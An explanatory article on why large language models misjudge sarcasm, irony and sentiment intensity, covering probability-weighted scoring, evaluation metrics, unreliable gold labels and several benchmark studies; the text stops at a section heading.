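# Why Large Language Models Misjudge Sarcasm, Irony and Very Strong Sentiment

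## What sentiment analysis measures, and what irony does to it

Sentiment analysis assigns a text a label or number for how favourable or unfavourable it is. Companies use it on product reviews. *Semantic Sentiment Analysis of Twitter Data* (2017) lists political science, economics and market research among the fields that use it on tweets, mostly to learn the mood of a crowd rather than what one person thinks. For a long time the usual tool was a fine-tuned classifier, which is a model, usually small, trained further on labelled examples of this one task. Many people now use a large language model instead, a general-purpose system such as the one behind ChatGPT, which has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Language models can usually tell a favourable text from an unfavourable one, but they do worse when the writer is being sarcastic or when the task is to judge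 how strong the feeling is.

### Polarity and intensity

Sentiment has a polarity, which is positive, negative or neutral, and an intensity, which is its strength regardless of polarity. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats polarity as the core of sentiment analysis and intensity as something the term sometimes includes.

If the only classes are positive and negative, the review sentence "I enjoyed this film" is positive. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019), which describes a competition where teams ran their systems on the same tweets, uses five classes, from −2 (highly negative) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (highly positive). "I enjoyed this film" would probably get +1 on that scale. On a scale from 0 to 10 with 5 as neutral, it might get a 7.

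"This is the best film I have ever seen" gets the same answer as the previous example on the two-class scale, but it belongs at the top of the other scales, at +2 or 10. So a tool can score perfectly on a two-class test and still judge intensity very badly, because the test doesn't measure it.

On the 0-to-10 scale, a single number represents both polarity and intensity. Polarity depends on which side of 5 the number falls, and intensity is its distance from 5, so 3 and 7 are equally strong but opposite in polarity. Some researchers record the two separately. In *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019), annotators chose a polarity category and then an intensity level from 0 (weak) to 2 (strong).

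### How a language model produces a score

The user writes a prompt such as "Rate the sentiment of this review from 0 (very unfavourable) to 10 (very favourable). Answer with the number only", followed by the review. If the prompt contains no worked examples, the model is doing the task zero-shot.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When the score comes next, a few numbers normally have most of the probability. The table gives invented probabilities for two reviews.

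| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Any other text | Likeliest answer | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 7 | 7.63 |
| Review B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 7 | 6.37 |

The simplest way to get a score is to take the likeliest answer, which is 7 for both reviews. That throws information away: as *TrustJudge* (2025) points out, two quite different distributions can end up with the same score. The alternative is to average the possible answers and weight each by its probability. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, use this formula, slightly simplified here in its notation:

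$$s = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k} k \cdot P(k)$$

$P(k)$ is the probability of the answer $k$, and $p$ is the total probability on valid answers. For review A, $p$ is 0.95 and the sum is 7 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.30 + 9 × 0.15 = 7.25, so the score is 7.25 / 0.95, or 7.63. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) applies the same idea to how hard a text is to read, but its formula leaves out the division by $p$. Without that division, review A would score 7.25, which is lower only because 5% of the probability went to something other than a number.

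Averaging pulls scores away from the ends of the scale. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the answer 10, 0.3 to 9 and 0.1 to 8. The most likely answer is 10, but the average is 9.5, and it can reach 10 only if every other answer has a probability of zero. This is one small source of compression, which means that the model's scores are less spread out than the reference scores. A scale that goes up to 10 has another problem. Some models split "10" into two tokens, so a program that looks only at the first token cannot tell a 10 from a 1. Licht and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 9 to avoid this.

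Many providers don't reveal these probabilities, and those that do usually give them as logarithms; a log-probability of −0.69 means a probability of about 0.5. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had 25 language models rate statements about their own behaviour, but only seven returned probabilities. The researchers therefore asked each model each question 30 times, at a setting that draws answers in proportion to their probability, and took the mean. With enough repeats, this mean converges on the weighted average.

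The probabilities change again with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out reasoning steps before it answers. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, explain that the model has already settled on a score in its reasoning by the time it gives one. Nearly all the probability then falls on a single number, so the weighted average is practically the same as the most likely answer. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, call this narrowing "sharpening".

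OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, warns that these probabilities measure how certain the classification is. They don't measure how likely it is to be right, so a model can assign 0.97 to "positive" for a sentence whose writer was furious.

### Irony, sarcasm and another meeting

In verbal irony, a speaker means something different from what the words literally say, often the opposite. *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (2022) distinguishes it from situational irony, in which events turn out contrary to expectation, as when a lifeguard needs saving from drowning. Sentiment tools have trouble with verbal irony because the opinion the words literally express differs from the speaker's.

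Sarcasm is verbal irony aimed at a target, usually to criticise or mock. *An Eye-Tracking Investigation of Written Sarcasm Comprehension* illustrates the distinction with two examples. "The weather is great today!", said in pouring rain, is irony without sarcasm, since nobody is to blame for the rain. "You're early!", said to a colleague who turns up half an hour late, is sarcasm. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023) describes a drift in everyday usage towards calling all verbal irony sarcasm and concludes that researchers may reasonably treat the two as one. A dataset with "sarcasm" in its name may well include irony that has no target.

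An office worker gets a fourth calendar invitation in one day and types to a friend, "Oh great, another meeting." A language model can be asked whether this message is sarcastic, whether its sentiment is positive or negative, and how strong that sentiment is. It can get one of these wrong and still get the others right. The correct answers here are yes, negative, and perhaps 3 out of 10, because the writer is only grumbling.

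| The model's answers | Notices the sarcasm | Gets the polarity right | Gets the intensity right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, positive, 8 | No | No | No |
| Sarcastic, positive, 8 | Yes | No | No |
| Sincere, negative, 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sarcastic, negative, 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sarcastic, negative, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model can easily give the seemingly absurd answer "sarcastic, positive, 8" when separate prompts ask about sarcasm and sentiment, because nothing forces the two answers to agree. It can also answer "sincere, negative, 3", which gets the score right but misses the joke. People often complain about meetings, so a model could arrive at "negative" from the topic alone. A good result on either a sentiment test or a sarcasm test is therefore weak evidence that a model would do well on the other.

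Intensity is the hardest of the three to recover, even for a model that has noticed the sarcasm. The obvious correction is to flip the literal score around the midpoint, so that $s$ becomes $10 - s$, but this assumes that the hidden feeling is exactly as strong as the stated one. There is no reason why it should be, least of all with a stock phrase like "oh great". Taken literally, that phrase might score a 9, which flips to a 1, where a reader would put real anger.

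### Irony that does not turn praise into blame

A more basic problem with the flip is that much of what people call sarcasm does not turn a positive into a negative. Bruntsch and Ruch (2017), in *Studying Irony Detection Beyond Ironic Criticism*, distinguish ironic criticism, in which positive words carry a negative opinion, from ironic praise, which does the reverse. *Irony and Thought*, a handbook chapter by Raymond Gibbs and Herbert Colston, gives a mock insult as an example: "You're such a total failure", said to someone who has just achieved an important goal. A tool that takes the words at face value scores this as negative. A tool that detects the sarcasm does too if it has learned to treat sarcasm as a sign of negativity.

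Exaggeration usually doesn't change whether a sentiment is positive or negative. Someone who writes "I queued for nine hundred years" is complaining whether or not the words are taken literally, but the complaint is milder than the literal words imply. *Creating and Characterizing a Diverse Corpus of Sarcasm in Dialogue* (2017) describes hyperbole as moving the strength of a statement up or down the scale from its literal meaning. A sentiment tool should get the polarity right but is liable to overrate the intensity. Understatement distorts intensity in the other direction, as when someone calls a very drunk man "a bit tipsy".

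Rhetorical questions can reverse their literal sentiment, but they don't always. "Who doesn't love a two-hour queue?" is positive in wording and negative in meaning, while "Could this queue be any slower?" is negative in both. Speakers can also sometimes be ironic while meaning what they literally say. *Where is the humor in verbal irony?* (Gibbs, Bryant and Colston, 2014) discusses the remark "I love drivers who signal before turning", made just after a driver has failed to signal. The speaker does love drivers who signal, but is criticizing the one who didn't, whom the sentence never mentions.

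Researchers disagree about whether all of this counts as irony. Gibbs (2000), in *Irony in talk among friends*, sorted the irony in students' conversations into five types: jocularity, sarcasm, hyperbole, rhetorical questions and understatement. The linguist Deirdre Wilson argues in *Irony, Hyperbole, Jokes and Banter* that hyperbole, banter and rhetorical questions are not inherently ironic and that a theory of irony should leave them out. If Wilson is right, reversal is more common within irony than the examples above suggest. That would not help a sentiment tool much, because dataset builders have often taken the broad view. The categories in *iSarcasm* (2019), a collection of tweets, include overstatement, understatement and rhetorical questions as well as sarcasm. A model that reverses the literal sentiment of every tweet in such a collection will get some of them wrong.

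### Ten texts and the usual measures

Researchers evaluate a model by comparing its answers with gold labels, the answers treated as correct. The next table has ten invented texts, each with a gold score from 0 to 10 and a model's prediction. Scores above 5 are positive, 5 is neutral, and scores below 5 are negative.

| Text | Gold | Model | Error (model − gold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Best film I have ever seen." | 10 | 9 | −1 |
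| "Lovely hotel, kind staff." | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| "I enjoyed this film." | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| "You total failure!" (to a friend who has just won) | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| "The shop opens at nine." | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| "The film runs for two hours." | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| "The plot drags." | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "I want my money back." | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| "Worst meal of my life." | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| "Oh great, another meeting." | 3 | 8 | +5 |

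Seven of the ten polarities are right, so accuracy is 0.70. Precision and recall look at one class at a time. The model called five texts positive, and three of them really were, which makes its precision for the positive class 3/5, or 0.60. There were four positive texts to find and it found three, a recall of 0.75. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

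The F1 for the positive class is therefore 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.67 for neutral and 0.75 for negative, and the average of the three, 0.69, is the macro-F1. Its usefulness is clearer when the classes are uneven. If 90 of 100 texts are neutral, a program that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 0.90, but its F1 is zero for the other two classes and its macro-F1 is only about 0.32.

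All these measures ignore distance. They count the 8 for "Oh great, another meeting" and the 6 for the film's running time as one mistake each. Mean absolute error includes distance. It is the average of the ten numbers in the last column, ignoring minus signs, which is 1.6 points. The SemEval-2016 organisers calculated the error within each class and then averaged over the classes, for the same reason that people use macro-F1, and *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2019) kept that measure.

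Signed error keeps the minus signs, so it shows whether a model rates too high or too low. Here it is +0.2, which looks like almost no bias because two large errors nearly cancel. The model rated the mock insult 6 points too low and the meeting 5 points too high. The signed error also hides errors at the polarity extremes, the two ends of the scale, where the model rated the best film 1 point too low and the refund demand and the worst meal a combined 3 points too high. Seeing this pattern requires calculating the signed error separately for strongly positive and strongly negative texts.

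### Where gold labels come from

Every number in the last few paragraphs depends on the gold column, which people produced. Usually several annotators read each text and pick a label or a score, and the researchers keep the majority label or the mean score. For intensity, some researchers show annotators two texts at a time and ask which is stronger, because comparing is easier than picking a number. A statistical model called the Bradley-Terry model then turns the choices into scores, so that a text scoring one unit above another should be judged stronger in about 73% of their comparisons. For sarcasm, researchers can also ask the writer, whose label may differ from readers' labels. In the *iSarcasm* project, writers explained their own sarcastic tweets and rephrased them without the sarcasm, and a linguist then checked the answers.

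Annotators disagree about sentiment, and researchers report how much, often using Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance. *Assessing Sentiment Strength in Words Prior Polarities* (2012) even denies that a word has one true sentiment value.

According to *Assessing Sentiment Strength in Words Prior Polarities*, annotators find a range of values acceptable. Song and colleagues similarly point out that, in subjective tasks generally, a model may give a sensible reading that does not match the gold label.

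Suppose five annotators score the sentiment of "Oh great, another meeting." Four hear the sarcasm and give it 2, 2, 3 and 3. The fifth is in a hurry, takes it as sincere and gives it a 9. That score raises the mean from 2.5 to 3.8, so a model that predicts 2.5 has an error of 1.3 points.

The problem is worse if all the annotators miss the sarcasm. Suppose the gold score for the meeting in the table of ten texts were 8 instead of 3, and the model's answers stayed the same. Accuracy would rise from 0.70 to 0.80 and the mean absolute error would fall from 1.6 to 1.1, although the model itself would be no better. A better model that caught the sarcasm and answered 3 would be scored as 5 points off, and nobody could tell that error from a real one without rereading the sentence.

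## Early tests: sentences every classifier missed and thirteen tasks for language models

Researchers who test sentiment tools often report a score without rereading the sentences behind it. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) reread more than a thousand sentences that four classifiers had all got wrong. In 2023 another group gave ChatGPT and three other language models thirteen sentiment tasks and compared their results with those of a small fine-tuned model. All of these systems are now far out of date, so their scores are not a guide to what a model can do in December 2026.

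### Sentences that four classifiers missed

Barnes and colleagues started from six English datasets of sentences labeled for sentiment, drawn from news reports, hotel reviews, tweets, movie reviews, product reviews and microblog posts. The movie-review dataset is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences and includes people's ratings of both the sentences and the phrases within them. The treebank has five classes, from strong negative to strong positive. The hotel reviews have four, with no neutral class, and the other datasets have only positive, neutral and negative.

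For each dataset, the researchers trained four classifiers on one part and tested them on another. The simplest was a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a sentence but ignores their order. Another was a neural network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. The other two, ELMo and BERT, had learned from large amounts of ordinary text before they were trained on sentiment labels. BERT was the most accurate on all six datasets, but it classified only 53% of the movie-review sentences correctly.

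The researchers then kept only the 1,113 sentences, out of 7,162, that all four classifiers had got wrong. The bag-of-words classifier may miss a sentence just because it ignores word order, but a sentence that BERT also misses is more likely to be hard or to have the wrong gold label. The researchers read the 1,113 sentences and judged 277 of the gold labels, about a quarter, to be clearly incorrect, which left 836 sentences. The next table gives rates calculated from their counts.

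| Gold class | Test sentences | Missed by all four | Share missed | Wrong gold labels among them | Share missed, without those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative | 294 | 106 | 36% | 3 | 35% |
| Strong positive | 475 | 109 | 23% | 14 | 20% |
| Negative | 1,742 | 299 | 17% | 49 | 14% |
| Neutral | 2,249 | 303 | 13% | 103 | 9% |
| Positive | 2,402 | 296 | 12% | 108 | 8% |

Wrong labels account for more than a third of the missed positive sentences but almost none of the missed strong negatives. Removing them therefore raises the strong negative rate from about three times the positive rate to more than four times. The count of 3 wrong labels among the strong negatives may be too low, though. In a footnote about one group of sentences, Barnes and colleagues say they did not count a label as wrong if only its strength was off. If they followed that rule throughout, a mildly negative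 sentence labeled "strong negative" stayed in the set as a classifier error.

### How much the number of classes explains

Part of the gap comes from the number of classes. Four classifiers guessing at random would all miss a three-class sentence about 20% of the time, which is (2/3)⁴. For a five-class sentence the figure is (4/5)⁴, or 41%. Real classifiers don't guess, but the same effect skews the comparison, because every strong sentence comes from the movie or hotel reviews, while most of the others come from datasets with only three classes.

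Looking at one dataset at a time avoids this problem, because every sentence then has the same set of possible labels. Strong sentences make up 28% of the treebank but 52% of the treebank sentences that all four classifiers missed, after excluding those with wrong labels. For the hotel reviews the figures are 26% and 52%, although that 52% is only 12 sentences out of 23. Strong sentences are therefore about twice as common among the failures as in each dataset overall, so the number of classes exaggerates the difference but doesn't fully explain it.

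In both datasets, the strong classes are smaller than the milder classes of the same polarity. Classifiers are therefore trained on fewer strong examples, which is probably one reason they favor the milder label when a sentence could fit either.

In these counts, as in accuracy, every wrong label counts equally, however close it is to the correct one, so answering "negative" for a strong negative review is an error. Barnes and colleagues do not report how many errors were such near misses.

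A small test of newer models suggests that near misses could be common. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on sorting users' comments on a product into three classes and then into five. Accuracy was 88% to 94% with three classes and 64% to 86% with five. In one five-class run, GPT-4o-mini classified 30 sets of comments whose gold class was "very positive". It got 24 right and called the other six "positive".

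### Irony in strong negative opinions

Barnes and colleagues also tagged the missed sentences for 18 phenomena that might explain the errors. A sentence could have several tags. These are some of the counts:

| Tag | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Mixed sentiment, such as "The plot was nice, but a little slow." | 185 |
| Non-standard spelling and hashtags | 180 |
| Idioms | 132 |
| Strong sentiment | 122 |
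| Negation | 97 |
| World knowledge | 81 |
| Sarcasm or irony | 58 |

Sarcasm and irony appear in only about one missed sentence in twenty. They may still have been a serious obstacle, because the count doesn't measure how common they were among the sentences that the classifiers got right. If only one in a hundred of those was sarcastic or ironic, such sentences were much more likely than others to be missed.

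The researchers did make this sort of comparison for negation. They suspected that classifiers would make more errors when a "not" was further from the word it negates. The average distance was 2.7 words in the sentences the classifiers got wrong and 2.5 in the ones they got right, a difference so small that it gives this plausible explanation little support.

In the strong negative class, Barnes and colleagues noticed that people often express their opinions ironically or by understatement. Two of their examples are "Better at putting you to sleep than a sound machine" and "All prints of this film should be sent to and buried on Pluto." Both reviewers plainly hated the film, but neither sentence contains a strongly negative word, and the first opens with "better".

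Some of these sentences also depend on knowledge of the world. "If Melville is creatively a great whale, this film is canned tuna" makes sense only to someone who connects Melville with a whale. The researchers found that the tags for world knowledge and irony often appeared together.

A classifier that takes the sound-machine sentence literally will fail a test of intensity because it misses the irony. A low score on strongly negative texts can therefore come partly from missed irony, and the total score alone can't separate the two weaknesses.

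Irony cannot explain all the misses, though. After wrong labels were removed, 103 strong negative sentences remained, but only 58 sentences of any class had the irony tag, so at least 45 of the strong negatives did not. Strong positive sentences also had a high miss rate, which the researchers attributed to difficult vocabulary and inventive word forms such as "fan-freakin-tastic".

The gold labels for strength also look unreliable. Of the 836 sentences, 198 had a strong gold label, but the annotators gave the "strong" tag to only 122 sentences in all, so at least 76 sentences with a strong gold label did not get the tag.

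In their final experiment, Barnes and colleagues trained one copy of BERT on 8,544 whole sentences from the treebank and another on its 155,019 rated phrases, then tested both on the difficult sentences. With phrase training, accuracy rose from 23.0% to 31.1% overall, from 23.9% to 38.6% on sentences with negation, and from 15.5% to 23.7% on those tagged "strong". On irony it fell from 20.8% to 18.8%, a difference of about one sentence.

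The sentence-trained BERT had by definition failed every movie-review sentence in the set, so some overall gain was likely whatever the new data contained. Even so, performance on irony didn't improve. Rated phrases can teach a model how "not" or "really" affects the words next to it. They help much less with a sentence about burying film prints on Pluto, where no phrase is negative until the reader works out the point of the whole sentence.

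### Thirteen tasks for ChatGPT

By 2023, researchers were asking whether general-purpose language models could do these tasks without special training. In *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested two OpenAI models, ChatGPT (12 May 2023 version) and text-davinci-003, and two open models, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2. The thirteen tasks covered 26 datasets, with at most 500 test texts from each. They ranged from plain polarity to detecting irony, detecting hate speech and identifying which feature of a laptop a reviewer is praising.

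The main comparison was between zero-shot language models and T5, a much smaller model fine-tuned separately on the full training set of each dataset. Each zero-shot prompt named the task, listed the permitted labels and told the model to return only the label. The table shows the results for polarity, intensity and irony. All are accuracy in percent except the irony row, which is the F1 for the ironic class multiplied by 100. "One fixed label" means giving every text the most common label from the training data.

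| Test | Classes | One fixed label | Flan-UL2 | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | Fine-tuned T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 48.0 | 98.2 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 5 | 18.6 | 51.6 | 48.6 | 52.4 | 65.6 |
| Treebank sentences | 2 | 48.6 | 96.4 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| Treebank sentences | 5 | 22.2 | 57.0 | 45.2 | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Implicit sentiment | 3 | 56.1 | 42.5 | 45.3 | 55.0 | 67.1 |
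| Irony in tweets | 2 | 59.0 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 68.7 | 79.4 |

With two classes, ChatGPT matched a model trained on the task, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that binary sentiment classification was "effectively solved". Their conclusion is compatible with the 2019 title, despite the apparent contradiction. An accuracy of 94% is excellent for most purposes, but the remaining 6% could consist largely of difficult sentences like the ones Barnes and colleagues collected.

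ChatGPT's accuracy on the treebank fell from 93.6% with two classes to 48.0% with five. The two-class version leaves out neutral sentences, which could explain some of the fall but, by a rough calculation, not all of it. Neutral sentences make up 19% of the treebank, so even if ChatGPT got every one wrong, they would account for only 19 of the 52 percentage points of error in the five-class test. Confusing positive with negative would add about 5 more, assuming ChatGPT did so as rarely as in the two-class test. That leaves at least 28 points, more than half of the errors, for positive and negative sentences that it gave the wrong strength or called neutral.

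The fine-tuned T5 also scored only 56.8% on the five-class treebank, slightly below Flan-UL2, so low scores on this test are not limited to language models. On Yelp, however, T5 was 13 points ahead of ChatGPT. T5 had trained on 585,000 labelled reviews, enough to learn where Yelp's customers draw the line between a positive review and a very positive one, while ChatGPT was given only the names of the classes. Some of ChatGPT's errors probably came from not knowing how people used the scale. If so, one example per class was too few to teach it, since its accuracy with those examples in the prompt was 51.5%.

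The implicit-sentiment test consists of laptop and restaurant reviews that express an opinion indirectly. ChatGPT did slightly worse on it than it would have by giving every review the same label. This is consistent with the older classifiers' trouble with strong opinions in neutral words, although Zhang and colleagues did not test that connection.

### ChatGPT's low irony score

The irony tweets come from a 2018 competition. A program that gives every tweet the same label, ironic, scores 59.0. ChatGPT scored 68.7, which is not far above that and well below the 76.6 of text-davinci-003, a model that performed about as well as ChatGPT on many other tasks.

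In the paper's 2023 preprint, Zhang and colleagues suggested that "over-alignment" might be the cause. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model using people's preferences among answers. The researchers thought this training might have made ChatGPT oversensitive to negative or offensive language, since it also did badly on hate speech. The main text of the published version omits this suggestion.

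Their own results with examples in the prompt suggest a simpler explanation. With one ironic and one non-ironic tweet, ChatGPT's score rose to 79.6, level with the fine-tuned T5, and with five of each it reached 84.3. Two tweets are too few to teach a model what irony is, but they can show it roughly where the annotators drew the line, which was probably most of what ChatGPT had been missing. Its advantage over fine-tuned models may not carry over to other data, since they did better again in SarcasmBench, a later comparison on six sarcasm datasets.

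### Problems with how researchers tested the models

Zhang and colleagues argued that most researchers tested a language model on only one or two tasks and then drew conclusions about sentiment analysis in general. The usual test format, a single sentence with a single label, is also little like the varied requests people make to a chatbot. And because researchers used different prompts, nobody could safely compare their results.

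To measure the effect of prompts, they had GPT-4 write five more prompts for each task and ran ChatGPT with all of them. Results on plain sentiment classification changed little, with a few outliers. Single words caused some of the problems. For example, "analyze" in a prompt could make a model produce a long explanation even when instructed not to.

Their remedy was SentiEval, a benchmark of 12,224 test items. Each item has one of ten prompts, picked at random, and about half also include worked examples. ChatGPT did best, with 47.6% of its answers exactly matching the gold label. The gap between two models can depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. On sentiment classification with one fixed style of prompt, Flan-UL2 had averaged 77.3% and ChatGPT 78.2%. With the varied prompts they scored 63.1% and 72.7%, so the gap grew from 0.9 to 9.6 points.

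### Newer models

Newer models have matched or beaten fine-tuned classifiers on plain polarity, and not only in English. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) compared zero-shot GPT-4 with a simple classifier trained on all the available data in several languages. GPT-4 did better on sentiment but not on tasks with many labels. In *NEPSEE* (2026), a benchmark of Nepali sentences, Claude Opus 5.5 and two Gemini models were given no training examples and reached a macro-F1 between 0.88 and 0.90 on three classes, about the same as the best fine-tuned classifiers.

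There is less evidence on intensity. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, ran eleven open models on five datasets, including the five-class treebank. They write that the gap between zero-shot models and fine-tuned classifiers is shrinking, but their scores are averages over all five datasets and don't show how much the treebank result has changed. A later comparison of GPT-4o with human readers uses phrases from the same treebank. In August 2025, Song and colleagues repeated the general claim that language models struggle with polarity extremes, sarcasm and irony, citing a single study.

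Irony was still difficult for the cheaper models of early 2025. Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert modelled their experiment in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) on the 2023 one and used tweets from the same competition. They report weighted F1, which is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.73 and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 0.41.

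Gemini called almost everything ironic. It recognised only 6% of the non-ironic tweets, or 38% with chain-of-thought prompting. Zhang and colleagues' measure would have partly hidden this fault because it ignores the non-ironic class. On their sample, a program that always answers "ironic" scores 0.59 by that measure and about 0.25 by weighted F1.

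## GPT-4o and human readers on 150,000 movie-review phrases

ChatGPT's accuracy on the treebank does not show how often it mistook praise for criticism or the reverse. In *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?* (2026), Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues counted such reversals for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model now well behind the best, using phrases from the same treebank. They read 457 of the reversals to find the causes and attributed only 30 to sarcasm.

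### How people rated the phrases

The treebank comes from *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013), by Socher, Perelygin and colleagues. They took short excerpts from reviews on Rotten Tomatoes and used a program to split each sentence into smaller and smaller phrases, down to single words. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for sst* lists the sentence "Yet the act is still charming here" with a score of 0.72 out of 1, and the phrase "still charming" has its own score of 0.74. The treebank's 11,855 sentences produced 215,154 different phrases, including the sentences themselves.

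Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, rated each phrase on a slider. They knew that the phrases came from movie reviews, but they saw each one alone and in random order, so that the words around it in the review would not influence them. The slider had 25 positions, from 1 (very negative) to 25 (very positive), with neutral at 13. If $m$ is the mean of the ratings, the published score is

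$$s = \frac{m - 1}{24}$$

which makes neutral 0.5. Messerschmidt and colleagues dropped phrases shorter than 20 characters, which left about 150,000. They counted a score of 0.4 or less as negative, a score above 0.4 and up to 0.6 as neutral, and anything higher as positive.

One rater out of three can move a phrase out of the neutral class. Two neutral ratings and one "negative" (position 5) give a score of 0.39, which counts as negative. Two "somewhat negative" ratings (position 9) and one neutral give the same score. Socher and colleagues report an average variance of 9.72, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 positions. The neutral class extends only 2.4 positions either side of the midpoint, so many phrases near a cut-off would probably have got a different label from three other people.

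### How often GPT-4o agreed

GPT-4o was prompted to classify each text as positive, negative or neutral and to justify its answer, using only the text and making no assumptions. The table compares its answers with the human labels. Percentages are shares of each row.

| Human label | GPT-4o: negative | GPT-4o: neutral | GPT-4o: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 35,349 (82.6%) | 7,203 (16.8%) | 230 (0.5%) | 42,782 |
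| Neutral | 14,408 (25.1%) | 39,082 (68.0%) | 3,990 (6.9%) | 57,480 |
| Positive | 2,505 (5.0%) | 15,601 (31.3%) | 31,661 (63.6%) | 49,767 |

GPT-4o's label matched the human label for 71% of the phrases. The two labels were opposites for only 2,735 phrases (1.8%), and 2,505 of these were positive phrases that GPT-4o labeled negative. In the remaining 94% of the disagreements, one of the two labels was neutral.

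GPT-4o gave the more negative label in 74% of all disagreements. This tendency probably explains part of its high agreement on negative phrases, since a model that often answers "negative" will match more of them. Messerschmidt and colleagues instead attribute the high agreement to length, because negative phrases tend to be longer and so give the model more information. However, they do not report agreement by length, and the pattern reverses when phrases are grouped by GPT-4o's answer instead of the human label. The human label matched 88% of its "positive" answers and 68% of its "negative" ones.

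The lean may come partly from the prompt, which did not mention movies. "Terrifying" usually describes something bad, but in a review of a horror film it can be high praise. The human raters gave 0.81 to a text beginning "Ends with scenes so terrifying I'm still stunned", but GPT-4o called it negative. Messerschmidt and colleagues used only one prompt, so it's unclear how much mentioning movies would have helped.

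The instructions for the human readers were also vague about what "sentiment" meant. Readers had to judge the emotional information in a phrase, which is not quite the same as whether the reviewer liked the film. The labelling instructions in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) are clearer, because annotators label the author's evaluation and can choose "No sentiment" for a sentence that only states a fact.

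### The 457 reversals that the researchers read

Messerschmidt and colleagues read all 230 negative phrases that GPT-4o had called positive. Of the 2,505 positive phrases that it had called negative, they read only the 227 with a human score of at least 0.8, which gave them two groups of similar size. They then sorted the phrases into categories they developed while reading. Their category table swaps the two group sizes, apparently by mistake, but this has little effect on the percentages.

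| Category | What the phrase does | GPT-4o positive, people negative | GPT-4o negative, people positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Uses sarcasm or an idiom | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Contradiction | Combines positive and negative wording | 38 | 34 | 72 |
| Comparison | Uses a simile or metaphor | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| Coping | Describes dealing with something disturbing | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Double negation | Negates a negative | 4 | 2 | 6 |
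| Other linguistic | Is often short or purely descriptive | 41 | 62 | 103 |
| Contextual | Depends on the viewer, another film or other outside facts | 118 | 57 | 175 |

These counts are not error rates. The phrases that GPT-4o wrongly called positive make up half of the sample but only 8% of all reversals. The sample also leaves out every phrase on which GPT-4o and the human raters agreed, so the 30 sarcastic phrases could be most of the treebank's sarcasm or a tiny fraction of it.

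Sarcasm accounts for 6.6% of the reversals overall and almost the same share in each direction, so the uneven sampling hardly affects this figure unless the 2,278 milder positive phrases that nobody read are very different. Barnes and colleagues had also found little sarcasm among the sentences that older classifiers misclassified. However, GPT-4o may also have missed sarcasm in some of the 7,203 negative phrases that it labeled neutral, which the researchers did not read.

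### Three phrases filed under sarcasm

Messerschmidt and colleagues print three of the 30 phrases, and GPT-4o seems to have missed the joke in only one of them.

That phrase is "This one aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit." The human raters gave it 0.09, close to the bottom of the scale, but GPT-4o called it positive. Scoring a direct hit is normally a success, but here the target is a toilet. The researchers classify the line as sarcasm and later discuss it as a contextual statement, arguing that it becomes negative only in the wider context of the movie. This seems wrong, because the human raters saw the line by itself and still understood it.

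The second begins "The only pain you'll feel as the credits roll is your stomach grumbling". The reviewer means the film is painless and makes people hungry, which sounds like a compliment to a film about food. GPT-4o classified it as positive. The human score was 0.39, just inside the negative class, but the researchers think the human raters misjudged it.

The third is "Going to win any academy awards", which the human raters scored at 0.81 and GPT-4o labeled negative. The fragment contains no sarcasm. "Any" is odd here without a negative word before it, so the full sentence almost certainly said that something was *not* going to win any, and GPT-4o seems to have filled in the missing "not". Messerschmidt and colleagues call this a hallucination in which the model wrongly assumed a common phrase. Filling in the word broke the instruction to make no assumptions, but it was probably a good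 guess about what the reviewer wrote.

### When the researchers sided with GPT-4o

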